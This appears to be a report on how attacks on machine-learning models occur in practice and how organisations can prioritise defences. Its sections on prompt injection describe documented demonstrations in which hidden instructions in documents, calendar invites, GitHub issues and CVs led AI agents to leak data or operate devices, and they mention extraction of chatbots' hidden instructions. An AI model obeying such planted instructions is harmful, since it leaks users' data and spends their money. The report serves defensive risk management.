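Phishers, spammers and card thieves try to get past automated filters all the time, but companies count these attempts as ordinary fraud or abuse, and nobody submits every phishing page to a catalogue of attacks. The 451,000 phishing sites are better evidence of how attackers behave than a few famous cases. Several detectors that did very well on data selected by researchers did notably worse on these sites, so the attackers' simple methods make detection harder.

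### Prompt injection outside the laboratory

Evidence about prompt injection has grown quickly, but much of it comes from demonstrations. *Multimodal Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) lists several "real-world incidents". In one, a document with hidden instructions made ChatGPT leak private data, and in another, a calendar invitation made Google's Gemini operate smart-home devices. Researchers carried out both attacks on real products, and presented the document attack at the Black Hat security conference. Neither attack has a known victim, and neither does EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot.

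*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) examines six more publicly documented cases. In one, the attacker hides instructions in what looks like an ordinary bug report on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. When the user asks an AI agent to deal with the report, the instructions make the agent leak data from the user's repositories. The user has done nothing unusual. The six cases were again demonstrations against real systems, and they were chosen to show different kinds of attack, so they are not evidence of which kinds are common.

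Some attacks have happened outside research demonstrations. In 2023, people extracted the hidden instructions of Microsoft's Bing Chat and Snapchat's My AI by typing requests to the chatbots, according to *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026). The harm was slight. Outsiders learned Bing Chat's internal codename, "Sydney", and the rules the two companies had given their chatbots.

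Job applicants are a more telling example. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a study that found hidden instructions in about 1 per cent of real CVs. The applicants presumably want a language model to recommend them, and the only technical skill they need is typing white text on a white page. They resemble the job seekers described in the earlier survey of 139 practitioners, who spammed a recruitment system. If the trick works, a better candidate loses an interview, and neither that candidate nor the employer is likely to find out.

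Hidden instructions are not always attacks, though. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* measured text on GitHub that was addressed to AI systems and hidden from human readers. The main use was harmless, with project owners directing their own agents. A scanner that counted every hidden instruction as an attack would greatly overstate the danger.

A malicious instruction can also fail to reach a model. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) separates how common injections are on public websites from how effective they are, partly because some AI systems read a page's full code while others receive only the text extracted from it. An instruction in a hidden part of the code might work on a system that reads the full code but be lost when only the text is extracted.

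According to Huang and colleagues, Microsoft's security team goes further and says that indirect prompt injection is one of the most prevalent techniques in real incidents. Microsoft sees far more reports than any academic team, so its view deserves some weight. But their summary gives no number, and a software company learns of many flaws from researchers who report them before anyone else has used them. Prompt injection also comes first in the list of language-model risks published by OWASP, a software-security non-profit, but that list ranks vulnerabilities rather than counting attacks.

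The cases show that prompt injection works against widely used products and that ordinary people try it when they have something to gain. None of them is a well-documented criminal attack with a measured loss. They are enough to make it unreasonable for a practitioner in 2026 to call the attack futuristic, but they don't give researchers proof that it already costs companies much.

### Is a simple trick an attack on a model?

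Researchers can correctly reply to Apruzzese and colleagues that an attacker who removes a logo has still attacked the model. Gilmer and colleagues criticise much of the research, but the definition they use covers any input an attacker intentionally designs to cause a mistake, and it doesn't require a gradient or an invisible change. A practitioner who says that nobody attacks models because nobody computes gradients has therefore ruled out only one method.

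Gradients mainly speed up the search for a good change. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which tested a detector in commercial use, considers an attacker without gradients, who could make random changes to a file, keep whichever worked best and repeat. This method is harder to use against network intrusion detectors, because outsiders usually can't query them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that the most practical attacks on them are simple changes that the attacker makes blindly.

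However, even if practitioners are wrong to ignore attacks on models, they can still be right to ignore many of the defences that researchers have offered them. If the real threat is a missing logo, a company gains little from a defence against tiny changes to pixels, and that defence may make its model less accurate.

### What the records miss

The crude attacks in the records may just be the ones people noticed, since a skilled attacker would leave fewer traces. But there is a good economic reason to expect few skilled attacks, because a phisher who can get past a detector by removing a logo gains nothing by putting money or effort into a more sophisticated attack.

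A criminal's main cost may be building a tool that produces many different attacks without an obvious common mark. The poster by Apruzzese and colleagues quotes the view that this costs more than finding an adversarial example. Attackers need this variety because defenders can block 10,000 copies of the same altered page as soon as they recognise one.

This explanation also implies that attackers will change their methods if defenders stop the simple ones. Gradient attacks could be rare because most detectors are still easy to fool in other ways. A company that greatly improves its detector might then face the attacks it had correctly ignored. For now, the phishing data suggest that few companies have detectors that good.

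### A threat that grows with access

A threat can also become more serious because a model is allowed to do more, even if attackers become no more numerous or skilled. For example, an email with hidden instructions might have a 1 per cent chance in any month of succeeding against the payment company's language model, which reads customers' complaints. If the model only drafts replies for staff, a success might waste 100 dollars of their time, so the expected loss is 1 dollar a month. If it can issue 200 refunds of 500 dollars before anyone notices, the expected loss is 1,000 dollars a month.

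More people may try to attack a model once success is worth 100,000 dollars, which would also raise the probability of an attack. Practitioners therefore have a reason to act before they see attacks. Their company decides what the model may do, so it knows when the possible loss has increased without having to predict criminals' behaviour.

A general prediction that the threat will grow deserves less weight than the case for taking agents seriously. Researchers had been publishing evasion attacks on image classifiers for about a decade when Apruzzese and colleagues looked for real-world gradient attacks and found none. The case about agents rests on an important change, which is that a model now reads what strangers write and can act on it.

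### Do the older surveys still describe the field?

Grosse and colleagues ran the largest survey of access between April and July 2023, and did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. That was sensible for a study of people who build models, but it leaves out many of the people who now connect language models to email, documents and payment systems.

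The questions may not fit such systems either. Someone who runs an email assistant for employees could truthfully say that outsiders can't query it, even though it processes emails from outsiders. The same survey today could therefore overstate the share of models that are closed to outsiders.

Other results have probably aged better. In 53 per cent of cases, the respondents' models used between 10 and 1,000 features (pieces of information about each example), which is typical of business records such as payments or sales. Companies still need models for those records, and buying a chatbot does not change how exposed a company's fraud model is to thieves.

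Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between practitioners' knowledge of AI security and outsiders' access to their models. They suggest that access may instead depend on the business model or the application. This finding may matter more now than it did in 2023. If companies decide on agents' permissions in the same way, they will connect an agent to an inbox because that makes it more useful, whether or not the staff know about prompt injection.

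### Which side is right about which systems

Anyone who considers attacks on models irrelevant is wrong in fields where attackers are always present, such as spam, fraud, malware and content moderation. The people who run these systems often know this, but may call their work fighting fraud or abuse rather than "adversarial machine learning". Facebook's layered filter is a serious defence against attacks on models, although a survey might not count it as one. These practitioners are mostly right to deal with simple tricks before gradient-based attacks. In these fields, researchers have overrated how sophisticated attackers are more than how real the threat is.

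For closed internal forecasting, practitioners have much the stronger case. A retailer that predicts next month's sales from its own records gives outsiders no model to query and little to gain from an attack. In the 2023 survey, 25.1 per cent of respondents reported that outsiders had no access to the training data, the inputs, the model or its outputs. Some of these models may still have been trained on public data, but warnings from research on image classifiers do not justify spending money on defending the rest.

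Practitioners are most likely to underrate the threat to language models that read untrusted text and can take actions. Their usual reasons for giving attacks low priority, such as outsiders being unable to query the model, often don't apply here, and researchers have repeatedly shown that the attacks work on real products. Nobody has good figures for how often criminals try them or what they cost. The priority should therefore depend mainly on what the model can do. An employer whose model summarises CVs could miss a good candidate, but a person can still read the CV. A model that can send files, run commands or pay money deserves high priority now, even in a company that has never seen an attack.

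## What should an organisation do about attacks it may not see?

A company can prepare for attacks on its models without knowing how often anyone tries them. It can start with practitioners' reasons for doing little. Those who believe a threat doesn't apply can check who has access to the model. Those who have never seen an attack can improve their chance of noticing one, and those who expect a wrong decision to do little damage can limit the damage it could do.

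### List each model and what it can trigger

For every model in use, somebody should write down who can influence its training data and inputs, and what its output can set off. The payment company's list might look like this:

| System | Outsiders who can influence it | What its output can trigger | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud model | Anyone who makes a payment | Approval of payments worth thousands of dollars | High |
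| Complaints assistant that issues refunds | Anyone who sends an email | Up to 100,000 dollars of refunds before anyone notices | High |
| Complaints assistant that drafts replies | Anyone who sends an email | Extra work for the staff who read the drafts | Low |
| Fraud scores for shops | Any shop with an account | Nothing directly, but a client could use the scores to copy the model | Medium |
| Forecast of next month's payments | Customers, but only through monthly totals | A staffing plan | Low |

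A model deserves high priority if outsiders can influence it and its output can do serious harm. Both versions of the complaints assistant read the same emails, but only one can spend money, so the company can rank them without estimating the probability of an attack.

The list's accuracy depends on what the people who fill it in know. The engineer in Mink and colleagues' study who thought that evasion required a break-in would have written "nobody" beside a model with a public interface. It is therefore better to ask what an outsider could type, upload, send or buy that would reach the model than to ask whether the model is vulnerable. The team that built the model and the security team should answer together, since neither may know the whole route. Even then, the list will omit any assistant that an employee has connected to an inbox without telling anyone.

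The priority also goes out of date when the system changes. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European standards body ETSI, requires companies that build or run AI systems to keep an inventory of AI assets and their connections, and to review the threats again whenever somebody adds or changes a setting. A company that changes settings every day could reserve the full review for changes that alter an entry in the inventory, such as a new data source or a new permission. If the payment company lets its drafting assistant issue refunds, the priority goes from low to high that day, even though the model is the same.

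ETSI also wants developers to manage the risk from functions that nobody needs, such as image input in a system that uses only text. An attacker could hide instructions for the complaints assistant in an attached picture. If staff look at customers' photographs themselves, the company can switch off image input and lose very little.

### Keep records that could reveal an attack

The payment company should log each payment as the fraud model received it, along with the model's answer, score and version. At two kilobytes a payment, a month's records need about two gigabytes, which is easy to store.

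Recording which version of the model approved each payment matters if the company retrains its model every month. Suppose the company learns from disputes in mid-March that a group of January payments was fraudulent. It may have trained the February and March models on those payments, labelled as honest. With good records, the company can find out what else these two models approved, go back to the January model and retrain without the bad data. But the thief fooled the January model, so the company also needs a temporary rule for similar payments.

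An organisation that uses a language model should log the text the model reads, where each part came from and every action the model takes. Otherwise, staff who discover that the model issued a strange refund may never find the email that caused it.

Logs help a company detect attacks only if it analyses them. ETSI requires companies to log what systems and users do but only recommends that they analyse the logs, so a company could meet the requirement and still miss every attack. Logs also contain personal data, and Mink and colleagues warn that monitoring a model's queries can create new privacy risks. The company should keep records until most disputes have come in, then delete them.

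#### Trusted test data

Trusted test data are examples that the company has carefully collected and labelled, and that outsiders and the training process can't change. Staff run each new model on them before release. If the old model caught 90 per cent of the frauds in the set and the new one catches 85 per cent, something may be wrong with the recent training data. A drop of that size is unlikely to be chance if the set contains 1,000 frauds, but it could easily be chance if the set contains 100.

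This test can reveal poisoning that makes a model generally worse. It won't reveal an evasion that works equally well on both models, and it can reveal a backdoor only if an example happens to contain the trigger. The examples also become outdated, so the company has to add new ones, and each addition gives an attacker another chance to get a malicious example into the set.

#### Checking a sample of decisions

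Staff can also check some decisions by hand without waiting for a complaint, for example by calling the cardholder. If they check 1,000 of the month's payments at random, they will probably see none of the thief's 200. Suppose that 10,000 of the company's ordinary payments exceed 1,000 dollars. If staff draw their 1,000 from payments of that size instead, they will see about 20 of the thief's. They will learn less about small frauds this way, so a sensible sample also includes some small payments.

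### Rehearse an attack

A company that has never noticed an attack can test whether it would notice one. It might ask a red team to try 20 different ways of getting past its fraud model over several months, without telling the people who monitor it. If those people notice six, the company can estimate its chance of noticing an attack at 30 per cent, although with so few attempts the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 54 per cent. Suppose the company also thought there was a 30 per cent chance that it would be attacked in a given year. If it noticed no attack that year, the estimated chance that it had suffered one would fall only to about 23 per cent.

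One of the 12 professionals whom Kakkad and colleagues surveyed recommended purple teaming, in which the people playing the attackers work with the defenders. After the test, they can show the defenders which attempts went unnoticed and help find out why.

The company should also rehearse its response. Staff could start with a few disputed payments and work out who can authorise switching off the model, what will approve payments in the meantime, and who will tell the shops. These questions can take days to settle during a real incident, though they are easy to answer in a meeting beforehand. The payment thief takes about 13,000 dollars a day, so a week's delay would cost the company more than 90,000 dollars.

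An organisation that runs exercises for AI incidents has to choose the right scenario, because practising for a phishing email won't teach anyone how to restore a poisoned model. ISACA's survey question about such exercises covered things like AI-enabled phishing and misuse of chatbots by staff, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes scripts that MITRE plans to publish for rehearsing a prompt injection against a company's chatbot. But a rehearsal tests only the attacks that somebody thought of, so a company that passes may still do badly against others.

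### Limit the worst error

The company can estimate its worst loss by multiplying the most that one wrong output can cost by the number of times an attacker could repeat it before somebody stops them. The complaints assistant can issue 200 refunds of 500 dollars, so the worst loss is 100,000 dollars. Limiting each refund to 50 dollars would reduce that to 10,000 dollars. If the company also limits the assistant to 1,000 dollars a day and notices the problem within three days, it can lose no more than 3,000 dollars.

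The limit has to be in ordinary software outside the model. If the company only instructs the assistant never to refund more than 50 dollars, an attacker can email it instructions to ignore that rule, and the assistant may obey. A payment system that rejects every refund above 50 dollars enforces the limit regardless of what the assistant has read.

A cap makes a customer with a genuine 300-dollar complaint wait for a person, and an attacker can still take small amounts up to the daily limit. A cap on money also does not protect confidential data.

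Narrow permissions can help with leaks. An email can make an assistant leak data only if the assistant can read something confidential and send it out. The company could let the complaints assistant open only the record of the customer who wrote, and reply only to that customer's registered address. Customers who hide instructions in their emails could then obtain only their own data, though someone who had taken over a customer's email account could obtain that customer's data. ETSI requires companies to grant an AI system only the permissions that its function needs. Attackers can still abuse those permissions, because an assistant that can issue refunds can also issue one that isn't owed.

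The company can require a person to approve expensive actions. The approver should see the amount, the receiving account and the customer's original email, because hidden instructions could also distort any summary the assistant writes. The approver should also get few enough requests to read each one properly. At one minute each, 400 requests a day would take almost seven hours, but there might be 20 if only refunds above 50 dollars need approval. Even a careful approver may believe a false but convincing complaint.

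The fraud model is harder to cap, because customers have good reasons to make large payments. The company could instead limit unusual totals for each type of merchant and hour of the day. The thief uses one type of merchant at one hour, and honest customers normally spend about 3,300 dollars a day in that combination. If the company held further payments for checking once the combined total reached 10,000 dollars, the thief could take at most about 6,700 dollars a day, half as much as before. Honest shoppers would trigger the limit in December, and a thief who varied the merchant and the hour could avoid it.

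### Choose which alerts to check

A detector for the fraud model raises about 10,000 false alerts a month, because even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate adds up over a million harmless payments. Suppose it costs 5 dollars to check an alert. Checking all of them then costs about 50,000 dollars a month. In a month with an attack, staff also check the 180 true alerts, for another 900 dollars, and stop 360,000 dollars of fraud. The checks therefore pay for themselves if the monthly chance of an attack exceeds

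50,000 / (360,000 − 900) ≈ 14 per cent.

That is about one attack every seven months. It is close to the 12.5 per cent at which a hardened model would pay for itself, so a company that considers hardening too expensive should probably not check every alert either.

But most of those alerts concern small payments, where even a real fraud costs little. If staff check only alerts on the 10,000 ordinary payments above 1,000 dollars, they face about 100 false alerts a month, which cost 500 dollars. They still see the thief's payments of 2,000 dollars, so the break-even chance falls to

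500 / (360,000 − 900) ≈ 0.14 per cent,

or about one attack in 60 years. If the true chance is 5 per cent a month, the company loses an average of about 32,000 dollars a month by checking every alert and gains about 17,500 by checking only the large payments. It doesn't need to know the probability precisely to prefer the targeted check.

The calculation assumes that staff recognise every real attack and check each alert before the payment goes through. It also assumes that the detector flags large honest payments no more often than small ones, which is optimistic because large payments are unusual. If the detector flagged 10 per cent of large honest payments, the company would spend 5,000 dollars checking 1,000 false alerts. The break-even chance would rise to 1.4 per cent, still far below 14 per cent.

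#### What the thief can do about it

A thief who discovers the 1,000-dollar threshold can keep every payment at or below it, and staff will then check none of them. How much the company still gains depends on how many payments the thief can make:

| Thief's response | Loss without the check | Loss with it | Break-even chance per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues with 200 payments of $2,000 | $400,000 | $40,000 | 0.14% |
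| Makes 200 payments of $1,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | 0.25% |
| Makes 400 payments of $1,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | Never pays |

In the middle case, staff catch nobody, yet the threshold has halved the loss. The company's records would not show this benefit, and a manager might cancel the check because it never finds anything.

Making smaller payments also reduces the thief's income. If stolen goods sell for half their price, 200 smaller payments bring in 100,000 dollars instead of 200,000, so the thief needs 200 more to make up the difference. At, say, 30 dollars for each stolen card, these cost only 6,000 dollars, which won't stop a thief who can get enough cards. But each extra payment gives a cardholder another chance to complain early, or the company another chance to see a pattern.

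The company can improve that chance cheaply by counting the alerts it doesn't check. For the thief's type of merchant and hour, the original attack would raise the monthly count from 20 to 200, and the one with twice as many payments would raise it to 380. Staff could also check a random 5 per cent of the alerts on smaller payments, which would cost about 2,500 dollars a month and give them about a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the thief's first 50 payments. However, they might stop that payment without realising it was part of an attack, because it would look much like any other fraud.

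### Do training and advocates change what people do?

All of these measures depend on people who have other work to do, and there is little evidence about how to get them to act. Kakkad and colleagues tried a practical exercise. They recruited 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University for a capture-the-flag challenge, in which players solve a security problem to find hidden text. The students had 15 minutes for each of two tasks.

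In the easier task, students typed sentences into a product classifier that retrained itself after every entry, until it was at least 80 per cent confident in each of six test cases. This showed how users' inputs change a model, but it wasn't an attack. In the harder task, they had to poison a bakery's chatbot so that it would mistake the shop's best-selling cookie for another product. Twelve students solved the easier task and none solved the harder one, though 53 per cent said 15 minutes had been enough time for the harder one.

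After the tasks, more students disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated, and students thought more highly of such contests as a way to learn about machine learning. Their interest in machine learning stayed the same, and they became slightly less convinced that the contests are good for learning about security. Kakkad and colleagues conclude that the approach engages interest in attacks on models, but these answers give that conclusion only limited support.

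The exercise can't show that training makes practitioners defend their models. The students volunteered in response to a call for security or capture-the-flag enthusiasts. Ten of them specialised in information security, and only 2 listed artificial intelligence as a specialty. The study had no comparison group. It measured the students' opinions before and after the exercise, but not whether they later tested a model or behaved differently at work.

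Mink and colleagues base their recommendations on what their interviewees lacked. They suggest that companies support security champions, enthusiasts within machine-learning teams who raise security with colleagues and talk to the security team. Studies in software engineering found that champions made developers more aware of security and more likely to adopt protections. Champions may have the same effect in machine learning, but Mink and colleagues didn't test this, and they point out that a champion may not know how to build a defence.

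Mink and colleagues therefore also recommend a specialist role or, where that costs too much, someone on the security team with a better understanding of machine learning. That person could at least help with simple steps, such as removing sensitive records from training data. In either case, the company should name the person responsible. Everyone else may then stop thinking about security, as earlier research found in software teams with designated experts. Mink and colleagues want ordinary developers to share the work, with specific tasks and time set aside for them.

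Mink and colleagues also recommend building defences into widely used libraries and cloud platforms, so that practitioners don't have to look for a separate tool. One interviewee thought that mentioning attacks in TensorFlow would reach many people. An experiment that Mink and colleagues cite supports the idea that the resources developers have at hand affect their work. Android developers who could consult only the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who had the official documentation or books. But the experiment concerned ordinary software. Practitioners may also leave a built-in defence switched off if it makes a model less accurate.

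For now, Mink and colleagues recommend lightweight monitoring, which leaves the model unchanged and so need not reduce its accuracy. Managers could also use it to judge whether a more expensive defence is worthwhile.

No trial seems to have randomly given some machine-learning teams training, an advocate or a built-in tool and then compared their defences with those of other teams. Such a trial would be feasible, because about 60 teams would probably be enough to detect the effect if an advocate raised a team's chance of noticing a simulated attack from 10 to 40 per cent. Until somebody runs one, a company that appoints an advocate should test whether it becomes more likely to notice attacks.

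### Standards and law

Four documents are especially relevant, and three of them are voluntary. The latest edition of NIST's taxonomy, from March 2025, is useful for looking up what an attacker needs and where a defence fails. It describes general methods, so a company still has to decide which ones suit its models.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue changes much faster. In September 2025 it contained 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE now updates it monthly and that a joint project with companies has added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

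ATLAS also now grades each technique by the evidence for its use. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research and "realized" if real attackers have used it, with "demonstrated" in between. Users can filter the catalogue by grade, so a company that suspects researchers of exaggerating can start with the techniques that real attackers have used. The grade doesn't show how often attackers use a technique, and a technique that nobody has noticed in use will keep a low grade.

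The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. ETSI's standard builds on it, as techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* explains, and on guidelines from British and American security agencies. ETSI issued an earlier version as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted the European standard that December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. It has 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models, and distinguishes what companies "shall" do from what they "should" do:

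| Measure | In ETSI's standard |
|---|---|
| Inventory of AI assets | Required |
| Only the permissions a function needs | Required |
| Logs of system and user actions | Required |
| Analysis of the logs | Recommended |
| Ability to restore a known good state | Recommended |
| Incident plan that the company has tested | Required |
| Independent security testers | Recommended |
| Training suited to each person's role | Required |
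| Design that allows human oversight | Recommended |
| Caps on spending | No specific provision |

Customers can make the ETSI standard a condition of a contract, even though it is not a law. Companies could then face the kind of requirement that Mink and colleagues' interviewees never received from clients. ETSI also lets companies weigh the cost of a control against their tolerance for risk, and accepts that some risk will always remain. A company could therefore use the standard to justify either an expensive programme or a modest one.

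The EU AI Act is binding, and its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, they must have measures against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. Other articles require the same systems to have logs and human oversight.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, they were due in August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

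A company that uses a model to screen job applicants should expect Article 15 to apply. It probably won't apply to the payment company's fraud model, because the Act's entry on credit assessment makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. Thieves have an obvious reason to attack that model, but the Act's categories presumably reflect harm to people's safety and rights more than losses to companies. The payment company therefore has to decide for itself how to defend the model.

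### When doing little is reasonable

Doing little about attacks on a model is reasonable when outsiders can't influence it, or when even the worst error they could cause would be cheap and easy to reverse. A retailer's sales forecast may meet both conditions. Suppose somebody still managed to corrupt it, and the worst result was 20,000 dollars' worth of unsold stock. A defence that cost 500 dollars a month and always worked would pay for itself only if such attacks happened more than once every 40 months on average. That seems unlikely for a forecast that no outsider can reach and nobody profits from spoiling.

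An organisation can also reasonably give low priority to attacks on some models that outsiders can influence. An example is an assistant that only drafts replies, as long as staff read the drafts and the assistant has no access to confidential records.

An attack's low probability is a weaker reason to give it low priority if a single loss could ruin the company. A firm with 300,000 dollars in reserve can't survive an attack that costs 400,000 dollars, even if taking the risk would save money on average. It should limit large payments or insure against the loss. If customers or patients would suffer most of the harm, a company also needs a better reason than its own low costs to give the attack low priority.

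Even if a model needs no special defence, somebody has to put it on the list, record why it needs none and review that decision when the model's data, users or permissions change. For the sales forecast, this might take an hour a year.
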